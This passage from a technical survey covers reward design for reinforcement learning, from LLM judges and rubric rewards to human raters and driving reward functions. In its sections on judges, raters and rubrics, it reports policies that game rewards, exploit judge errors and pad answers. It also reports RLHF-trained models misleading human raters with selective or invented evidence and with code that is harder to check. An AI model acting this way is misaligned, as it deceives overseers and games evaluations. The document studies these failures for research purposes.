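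The test answers came from other models, none of which had been trained against the judge, so they may have included very few of the answers that a policy learns to produce to exploit the judge's errors. A judge that scores 99% of ordinary answers correctly can still be a bad reward if the policy can reliably produce the kind it gets wrong.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential for training a good judge, but their results have another possible explanation. A judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning probably copies its blind spots too, so a policy that learns to exploit the copy will also get high marks from the original. A judge trained only on scores has different blind spots, and the reference judge can detect when a policy exploits them. If this explanation is right, reward hacking occurred in both groups, but the reference judge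 could detect it only in policies trained with score-only judges. The experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations, since no people graded the policies throughout training.

Rafailov and colleagues had found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness. In the methods they studied, the policy's probabilities imply a ranking of any two answers. Among policies of the same size, the rate at which this ranking matched human preferences had no visible relation to the quality of the policy's summaries.

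The most convincing test of a judge is to train a policy with it, but this takes far more compute than scoring a fixed test set. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a test that needs less compute, in which a model writes eight answers to each creative-writing prompt and the judge picks a winner through head-to-head comparisons. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, then compares the winners with a standard set of answers. This tests the kind of choice that a judge makes during policy training. But the eight answers come from a model that has never trained against the judge, so they are unlikely to include the answers that a policy would learn to produce after a thousand training steps.

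### People as raters

If model judges are this easy to mislead, human raters are the obvious alternative. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined how training a policy for human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects human judgement. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could count the raters' mistakes.

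In the first task, the policy, a version of Llama-2-7B, read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In one run, the reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. In another, it was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two chatbot answers.

The second task was to write programs for difficult exercises. No large set of human verdicts existed, so the researchers first watched how people check programs. Because these people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers based the training reward on whether a program passed the exercise's two simplest tests. This reward agreed with individual raters (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.63).

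The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to evaluate answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each question about a passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the policy had produced an answer.

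| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate before training | Raters' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first case, raters were wrong more than half the time after training. The researchers tested whether wrong answers had become more persuasive by looking at questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward, raters accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. For programs, the rate rose by 18.3 percentage points.

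In the calculation with invented medical guidelines, J fell during training although the judge had not changed. Here, the raters had the same skills, time and incentives for both versions of the policy. Because they accepted more of the wrong answers, J would fall here too, unless they also accepted more of the right ones.

The raters' comments suggest how this happened. On the passages, the trained policies chose evidence selectively or invented it, and argued consistently for false conclusions. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes people look for, and some faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote. An automatic detector did no better than chance here, although it had scored 99.3% on one standard measure of accuracy when tested on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

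The results are limited because the policies were small and are now several generations old, and the raters worked under time pressure. The policies also trained on automatic proxies for human judgement rather than on these raters' verdicts, and in the programming task the proxy was a very weak verifier. In one way this makes the main finding more striking, because the policies learned to exploit the proxies and the effect carried over to people. But the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if careful experts with plenty of time had supplied the reward.

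People can also check whether training has worked. In a small blind comparison, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) asked non-experts and four model judges to choose between answers from a policy before and after training. By majority vote, the people preferred the trained policy 50.7% of the time and the untrained one 8.7% of the time, and called the rest ties. The model judges' majority preferred the trained policy 63.3% of the time and the untrained one 13.3% of the time. There was no answer key to check these preferences against, and Wen and colleagues had shown that approval can rise while correctness stays the same. People can also approve of flattery, a concern OpenAI faced with a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

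### Overall scores and comparisons

Some of the problems with judges come from asking them for a score out of ten. There is no fixed standard for a 7 in humour or sympathy, so a judge may give the same joke a 6 one time and an 8 the next. GRPO can turn this random variation into a strong training signal. Asking which of two jokes is funnier avoids the need for a scale.

A developer can also use only the order of the scores. *GOPO* (2026) does this because reward models usually learn from comparisons, which show which answer is better but contain little information about how much better. *ArenaRL* (2026) turns a ranking of N attempts into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, and then calculates advantages as usual.

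Suppose a judge gives four attempts 9.0, 6.2, 6.1 and 6.0. The two approaches reinforce them as follows:

| Score | Advantage from scores | Reward from rank | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.34 |
| 6.2 | −0.50 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 6.1 | −0.58 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 6.0 | −0.66 | 0 | −1.34 |

If the 9.0 is a fluke, ranking reduces the harm, because the attempt would get the same advantage with a score of 6.3. But ranking also exaggerates the trivial differences among the other three attempts. Ranking works best when the judge's order is more reliable than the gaps between its scores, and worst when several attempts are equally good.

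A judge can rank attempts directly by comparing each one with every other and rewarding each for its share of wins. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, from 28 for eight attempts to 2,016 for sixty-four. Training a policy this way took Liu and colleagues about six times as long as training with overall scores.

*Tournament Style RL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares attempts with a fixed set of reference answers instead. Before training, the developers collect a few answers that range from poor to good and rank them. During training, the judge compares each attempt with each of these answers, and the reward is the share of comparisons the attempt wins, so an attempt that beats seven out of ten gets 0.7. The method did better than existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the answers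 without knowing their source also judged its answers better.

Using several fixed opponents limits the effect of any one mistake, so a worse attempt is less often ranked above a better one, though good and bad attempts in a group more often get the same reward. Suppose one attempt should beat seven of the ten reference answers and another should beat five, and the judge gets each comparison wrong 10% of the time, independently. Their expected rewards are 0.66 and 0.50. The better attempt finishes ahead about 81% of the time, ties 13% of the time and finishes behind 6% of the time. A single direct comparison by the same judge would put the worse attempt ahead 10% of the time but would never produce a tie.

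When each attempt is compared with a set number of reference answers, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the group size. With ten reference answers, a group of 64 attempts requires 640 comparisons. A group of eight requires 80, which is more than comparing every pair would take. *RRC* (2026), which uses a similar method, found that a few reference answers were enough. It takes them from a separate, unchanging policy so that the standard does not shift during training. The judge can also repeat each comparison several times and use the majority result.

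Reference answers can help a judge that still gives its own verdicts. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* found that weaker judges became substantially more accurate when they could consult an answer from a leading model. Stronger judges could benefit too when the reference answers were written by people.

None of this removes systematic errors. If a judge prefers long answers, a long attempt will beat most reference answers, however many there are. *SERL* (2025) rewards attempts by their share of wins but still needed a separate correction for length. It counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and gives extra credit to shorter answers that win.

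In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies also exploited judges that compared responses directly. A judge without reasoning again led to severe reward hacking. With a reasoning judge, the Llama policy again learned to mislead, and did so more successfully than the policy trained on overall scores. It scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, which include programming and mathematics, compared with 39.1% for the earlier policy and 86.8% for o3.

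Those judges compared attempts with one another, so the result does not show how well a fixed set of reference answers would have worked. A fixed set stops helping once the policy beats every reference answer on every attempt, because the rewards then all equal 1 and give GRPO no training signal. The developers must then find and rank better answers, and if the policy already writes better than its raters, that ranking is as hard to get right as the original scores were.

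## Experiments with written rubrics

With a rubric, the judge no longer has to decide what makes an answer good. Experts can also read and correct the criteria, which they cannot do with a reward model. But the judge may misapply the criteria, and the criteria may omit something important.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, reward an attempt with the share of the rubric's total weight that it earns:

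reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is the weight of a criterion, and each c is 1 if the judge finds that the attempt meets that criterion and 0 if not. The researchers use four fixed weights: 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are common or risky mistakes. They word pitfalls positively, so an attempt earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

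A rubric for the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets might have one criterion of each kind:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the tablets | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns about the kidneys | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids calling the combination safe for everyone | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
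| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Answer B says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure but not that it can make the tablets less effective, so it misses the first criterion. Answer C makes every useful point but also tells the woman that the combination is safe for everyone. It still scores higher than B because the rubric gives slightly less weight to avoiding that mistake than to the essential point B missed. The people who set the weights therefore decide how much useful facts can make up for a dangerous error.

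If these three answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be +1.40, −0.86 and −0.54. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 but doesn't change the advantages, because the total is the same for every answer to a prompt. RLVR fits the same formula, with a single criterion that a program can check.

The judge can also read the whole rubric and give the answer a single score from 1 to 10, so the developer doesn't have to choose weights. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results this way, although a single score makes it harder to see why one answer scored higher than another.

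### Gains over an overall mark

Language models with access to reference answers wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, using GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers against the rubrics, and compared the result with training on overall marks from GPT-4o-mini.

The best rubric method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using a separate rubric for each question worked better than applying a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, to all of them.

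In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 of the HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark | 23.9% |
| Overall mark from a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
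| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with a plain overall mark, showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, a rubric written without a reference answer added 8.1, and a rubric written with one added 12.0. The rubric written with a reference answer also did about as well as rubrics written by physicians, so experts may be able to contribute by writing good answers instead of lists of criteria.

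Training with rubrics has an advantage on HealthBench, which also grades answers with rubrics. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded the policies in both training and the HealthBench test, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but it is better evidence that the policy itself improved, because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key.

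### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Ten months later, three of the same researchers and other colleagues at Scale AI examined how reliable such judges are. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and on scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their reference judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which were not used in training, graded the policies' answers.

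On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

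| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected about two in every three new credits. The true share of mistakes may be higher, because a credit stood if even one panel member accepted it. The share could have risen because the policy got better at exploiting the judge, or because it was running out of real improvements. Either way, the later steps mostly rewarded the judge's mistakes. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their share of rejected credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

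GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each of 53,447 rejected credits, and another model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A judge that made this mistake with answer B above would raise its reward from 0.66 to 1.00, putting it ahead of answer A.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied. It might count "check with your doctor first" as a warning about the kidneys.
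- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related but different statement, such as a warning about stomach bleeding in place of one about the kidneys.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but both models' mistakes were split among the groups in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. The judges' instructions already required them to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, so the mistakes in the first group did not come from a missing instruction.

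To see how this affected the policies, the researchers tested the medical ones on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 (peak) | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 (peak) |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy gained 7.8 points by step 200 and then lost 1.5, finishing 6.3 points above its starting score. By this measure, training with even this weak judge was much better than no training. But the judge's own scores kept rising after the policy peaked, so they didn't show the decline.

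### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a bad answer if the rubric doesn't mention what is wrong with it. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in the medical policy trained with the stronger judge, comparing its answers to 500 questions with those of the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

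| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

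Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for inclusion tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false ones. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining a policy with more balanced rubrics. The explanation is still plausible, because a rubric's writer can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it could be wrong.

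Some criteria directly require padding. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from the collection that both groups used, for a question about the age at which children tend to get a common elbow injury. One criterion requires each of the injury's two technical names to appear at least twice. Another requires a separate section on the upper age limit, while a third requires a brief, direct answer.

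The comparison without the rubric also has weaknesses. The panel had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, so its verdicts partly reflect those instructions. On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and the panel's majority preferred the untrained model on 57% of the questions with a clear winner. No people compared the answers. The experiment shows that a rubric score can rise while a general judgement of the same answers falls, but not how often doctors or patients would agree with that judgement.

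Training with a better judge reduced the loss in quality but did not eliminate it. When GPT-5.4 alone compared the trained policies with the untrained model, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### How little grading can cost

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye had found that training tolerated moderate random errors. With a fourth researcher, they then studied the real errors of judges that apply rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* presents the results for Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. The team screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 for training. Three expensive reference judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then graded the trained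 policies with the benchmarks' own rubrics. The 8-billion-parameter policy obtained these scores on difficult HealthBench questions:

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the reference judges | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81% | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

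Across the three fields, training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge gave scores that were on average 1.0 point out of 100 below those from the best judge for each test. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% agreement, often gpt-oss-20b, gave scores within 2.7 points of the best on average. However, on a mixed set of easier and harder HealthBench questions, this approach scored 6.2 points below the best judge and achieved less than half of the available improvement.

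Very weak judges made policies worse. LFM2 24B was little better than chance, and when the smallest policy was trained with it, the policy's score on the difficult questions fell from 0.08 to 0.03 and its answers shrank from about 800 tokens to about one. Qwen3 8B is more worrying because its agreement was close to Grok's, yet it halved the larger policy's score. The researchers could not explain why. Agreement on a fixed set of answers only roughly predicted what happened in training, as with the overall judges that Liu and colleagues tested.

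The low-cost choices also benefited from hindsight, because the team picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how all the policies performed. A developer with a new task would have to pay for similar trials to do the same.

A full HealthBench run used 120 questions per step, eight attempts at each and about 100 steps, or 96,000 attempts. At the prices that the team recorded, grading them would cost:

| Judge | Per 1,000 attempts | For 96,000 attempts |
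|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | $12,787 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | $9,571 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | $43 |
| gpt-oss-20b | $0.08 | $8 |

Grading with Claude Opus 4.6 costs an estimated 296 times as much as grading with Gemma 4 26B, mostly because Opus has a higher price per token. Opus also processes about four times as many tokens, mainly because it graded one criterion at a time while Gemma graded up to three together. Actual costs would differ from these estimates, partly because answers often get longer during training.

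### Why the two results are compatible

An inexpensive judge can be a strong one, so the two studies may not disagree as much as they seem to about whether a developer can trust one. Mahmoud and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their strong judge, and it was also one of the 12 judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, where it counted as inexpensive. Even the smaller gpt-oss-20b agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on about 90% of criteria, well above GPT-4o-mini's rate.

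The runs also differed in length. Five passes through 12,519 medical questions, with 16 attempts per question each time, come to about a million attempts, ten times as many as in the cheaper study. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini was about 1 point behind the policy trained with the other judge at step 100 and 3.9 points behind at step 450, so a study that stopped early would have found little difference between the judges.

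The studies differ most importantly in how they define success. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* measures it with the rubric, so its reference judges could detect credit that a training judge gave wrongly, but not omissions in the rubric itself. There are signs of the same problem in this study. On legal and financial questions, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and by the end of training between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off. The team did not test whether the extra length was useful detail or padding.

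The team also did not train any policy with its reference judges, because that would have cost too much. Some cheap judges rival the best of the other judges tested, but the results don't show that they match a judge that costs $133 per thousand attempts.

Both teams work at companies that supply training data, Scale AI and Handshake AI, although one member of the second team is also at ETH Zurich. Both conclusions suit these companies' interest in rubrics, since cheap grading leaves more money for writing rubrics and incomplete rubrics create demand for better ones. Scale AI also found that machine-written rubrics can match those of physicians, which is less convenient for a company that sells expert work.

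Together, the experiments suggest that once a judge is reasonably accurate, a developer may gain more by improving the rubric than by paying for a better judge, though nobody has compared the two directly.

### Making a rubric harder to exploit

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. If a tidy summary always satisfies "well organised", the policy can learn to open every answer with one. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by randomly leaving out part of each rubric, typically 30% or 50% of the criteria, with a new selection at every step. They score all attempts at a question on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO's comparisons between attempts are still fair.

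Suppose one answer is ahead of its group on a single criterion worth 1 point, and another is ahead on ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both leads average 0.5, but the first is either 0 or 1 while the second is usually between 0.3 and 0.7. An answer that relies on one criterion is reinforced less consistently than one that is better in many ways, though by the same amount on average. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

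They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on questions from other benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy and subject | Peak without dropout | Late score without dropout | Late score, 30% left out | Late score, 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
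| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. By step 600, the larger science policy's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. Stopping the ordinary run near its peak would have given a score about 10 points higher than the dropout run's late score.

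The gains in medicine may be due to chance. The largest, 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter policy, came from a run that scored 26.2, but a second run with the same dropout rate scored 23.1, almost the same as without dropout. The gains in science are more believable because they are larger and also appear in a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, although each comes from a single run.

Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens dropout. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole, so that the requirement disappears half the time. In their main comparisons, the grouped version scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain comes from the same medical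 setting, where they ran each method twice. In the other pair of runs, the grouped version scored 1.1 points lower.

To stop training at the right time, a developer needs a signal other than the judge's score. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to those answers with the rubric and with only the question. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising until about the end of training. But the signal depends on the rubric, so it cannot reveal faults that the rubric leaves out.

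Another approach is to adjust the rubric as the policy changes. POW3R gives more weight to the criteria on which attempts at the same question differ most, because the policy can learn most from them at that moment. Yang and colleagues tested a simplified version in medicine, and it scored 27.0 late in training, below the 28.2 for an unchanged rubric. They suspected that this version gave more weight to the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

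Reweighting and dropout work only with existing criteria, so a new fault requires a new criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research on deriving criteria during training from comparisons between pairs of answers, on the grounds that a fixed list misses faults that appear only as the policy changes. Similar reasoning supports training a new reward model on a policy's latest answers. If the policy started to invent clinical guidelines, for example, a reviewer who noticed could add a criterion against it before it became common. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest as next steps adding criteria during training and using more criteria that penalise errors, but they tested neither.

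## Driving: audits of reward functions, simulator studies and road use

In driving, a program can do much of the scoring that would need a judge for written answers. A simulator can check several times a second whether the car has collided with something, left the road, run a red light or made progress, but it can't check whether the driving is courteous or appropriately cautious.

### Why the weights are a judgement

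Reinforcement learning needs a single number as its reward, so someone has to decide how much each measurement counts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what that number may have to cover: progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside. These come in different units, and a late passenger, a cyclist, a taxi company and a resident of the street would all weight them differently. The right balance may also vary between regions with different driving habits.

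Even progress along a route, which is easy to measure, is hard to reward correctly. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway earns an average of 0.5. So does a service that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service.

One suggestion is to express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes removing a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. If a passenger's time is worth 30 cents a minute, a minute's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of a death by at least 1 in 39 million. This makes the trade-off explicit and easy to criticise, but somebody still has to choose both prices, and frightening a pedestrian is much harder to price.

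Driving benchmarks also contain such judgements, and they conflict. The Apple paper *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) compares the scoring rules of two benchmarks. CARLA, a widely used simulator with its own test routes, penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan, which builds its tests from recorded traffic, has no penalty for running the light, and doing so can even raise the score because nuPlan rewards progress and penalises hard braking.

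### An audit of published reward functions

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail, nine of which left out information that they had to request from the authors. They applied eight sanity checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks in the table is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

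| Question about the reward function | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving instead of the results? | Yes, in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 functions scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenager's crash rate |
| Can bad driving raise the score? | No disastrous cases; one racing car kept to the middle of the track when it should not have |
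| Does it leave out something important? | No count; passengers' comfort is their example |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count; separate penalties for collisions and repairs are their example |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
| Does the paper describe the task completely? | Only 1 of 10 did |

Reward shaping adds points for driving in ways that usually help, such as staying in the middle of the lane. Designers use it because real results, such as arriving safely, come too rarely to guide a system that has just started learning. But a penalty for changing lanes, which one of the papers used, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues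 studied in detail mentioned such a guarantee or separated the extra points from the true reward.

The simplest comparison to apply is between crashing and staying parked. In the reward that accompanied the original CARLA simulator, the car earned a point for each metre of progress. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, a completed one-kilometre drive scored 1,003, a drive that ended in a crash halfway scored 501, and staying parked scored 0. A policy that always crashed halfway would therefore score higher than one that stayed parked.

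Two of the nine functions ranked these outcomes correctly. To test how much risk they accepted, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal value. Let p be the share of trips that succeed at that point. Then

p = (score for parked − score for crash) ÷ (score for success − score for crash)

distance per crash = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

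Here p ÷ (1 − p) is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half-trip that ended in the crash.

One of the two functions came from a 2018 study by Isele and colleagues, who trained a policy to cross intersections. It gave 1 point for getting across, took away 10 for a collision and took away 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that takes four seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds:

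| Outcome | Time | Points for time | Other points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 4 s | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 2 s | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Never moves | 20 s | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

The break-even share of safe crossings, p, is (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1), or 0.835. At that share, a car makes about 5.1 safe crossings for each crash and crashes every 0.11 km. Any policy that crashed less often than this would score better than a car that never moved.

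Each extra second loses 0.05 points, and a crash scores 10.9 points less than a safe crossing, so a policy that maximised this reward would accept an additional 1-in-250 risk of a crash to save one second. The break-even distance also depends on the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections with a blocked view. If nothing else changed, staying still would then lose 3 points, and the break-even distance would fall to about 47 metres.

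The most cautious of the nine reward functions broke even at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The comparison is a little unfair to the reward functions, because intersections are more dangerous than the average stretch of road, the human figures cover only crashes reported to the police, and one of the nine functions was for a racing video game. However, these differences are small relative to a factor of 2,000.

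A break-even point also doesn't predict how a trained policy will drive. The policy still loses points for every crash, so it will avoid crashes whenever it can do so without giving up much reward, and the weights matter most when safety and speed conflict.

Fixing the reward by raising the collision penalty would take an enormous increase. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a figure of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. For the intersection reward to break even at that crash rate, the penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 75 million. An agent that crashes often early in training would then learn to stay still and never get the practice it needs.

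Knox and colleagues reply that developers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves, or could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They tested neither idea. They also show why designers are unlikely to find the right weights by tuning the reward until the policy drives acceptably. Such tuning fits the reward to one algorithm and one set of test conditions, and the reward's faults may appear only with longer training or on other roads.

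### Adding a safety reward to imitation

Imitation learning is one way to get a policy that already drives reasonably well. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo combined it with a reward. Copying human drivers works well in ordinary traffic, which makes up most of the recordings, but dangerous moments are rare in the data and the policy gets no explicit information about what makes them dangerous. The team therefore trained one policy on a weighted combination of imitating the recorded driver and earning a high reward.

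The reward covered only safety, not comfort, courtesy or traffic law. It penalised the car for getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. Once the team had chosen suitable settings, a penalty graded by distance worked better than one based only on whether a collision had happened.

The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. To find the difficult ones, the team trained a classifier to predict whether an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash in a simulation of each segment. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered along the route as a percentage of the distance the human driver covered.

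| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Copying plus reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation policies. Across all segments it failed slightly more often, though the difference was within the variation between training runs. It also covered less ground, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. When the researchers added a small reward for progress, the policy went much further without a large increase in failures. A large progress reward made it less safe, the same weighting problem Knox and colleagues describe.

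The policy trained on the reward alone swerved and accelerated abruptly, while the policy trained on both the reward and human recordings steered and accelerated much like a human driver. This second policy also learned most traffic rules from the recordings, because the reward did not cover them. The reward added an explicit penalty for contact, which matters because imitation training barely distinguishes a drive that scrapes a parked car from one that just misses it.

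The researchers classified 40 failures from each policy, and the results fit this account. The imitation policy with simulator practice had 16 minor scrapes and 8 departures from the road, while the combined policy had 8 scrapes and 2 departures. Seven of the combined policy's failures came from straying into another lane or merging badly, compared with none of the imitation policy's. Because the reward did not account for lanes, training on it may have weakened the lane-keeping learned from imitation.

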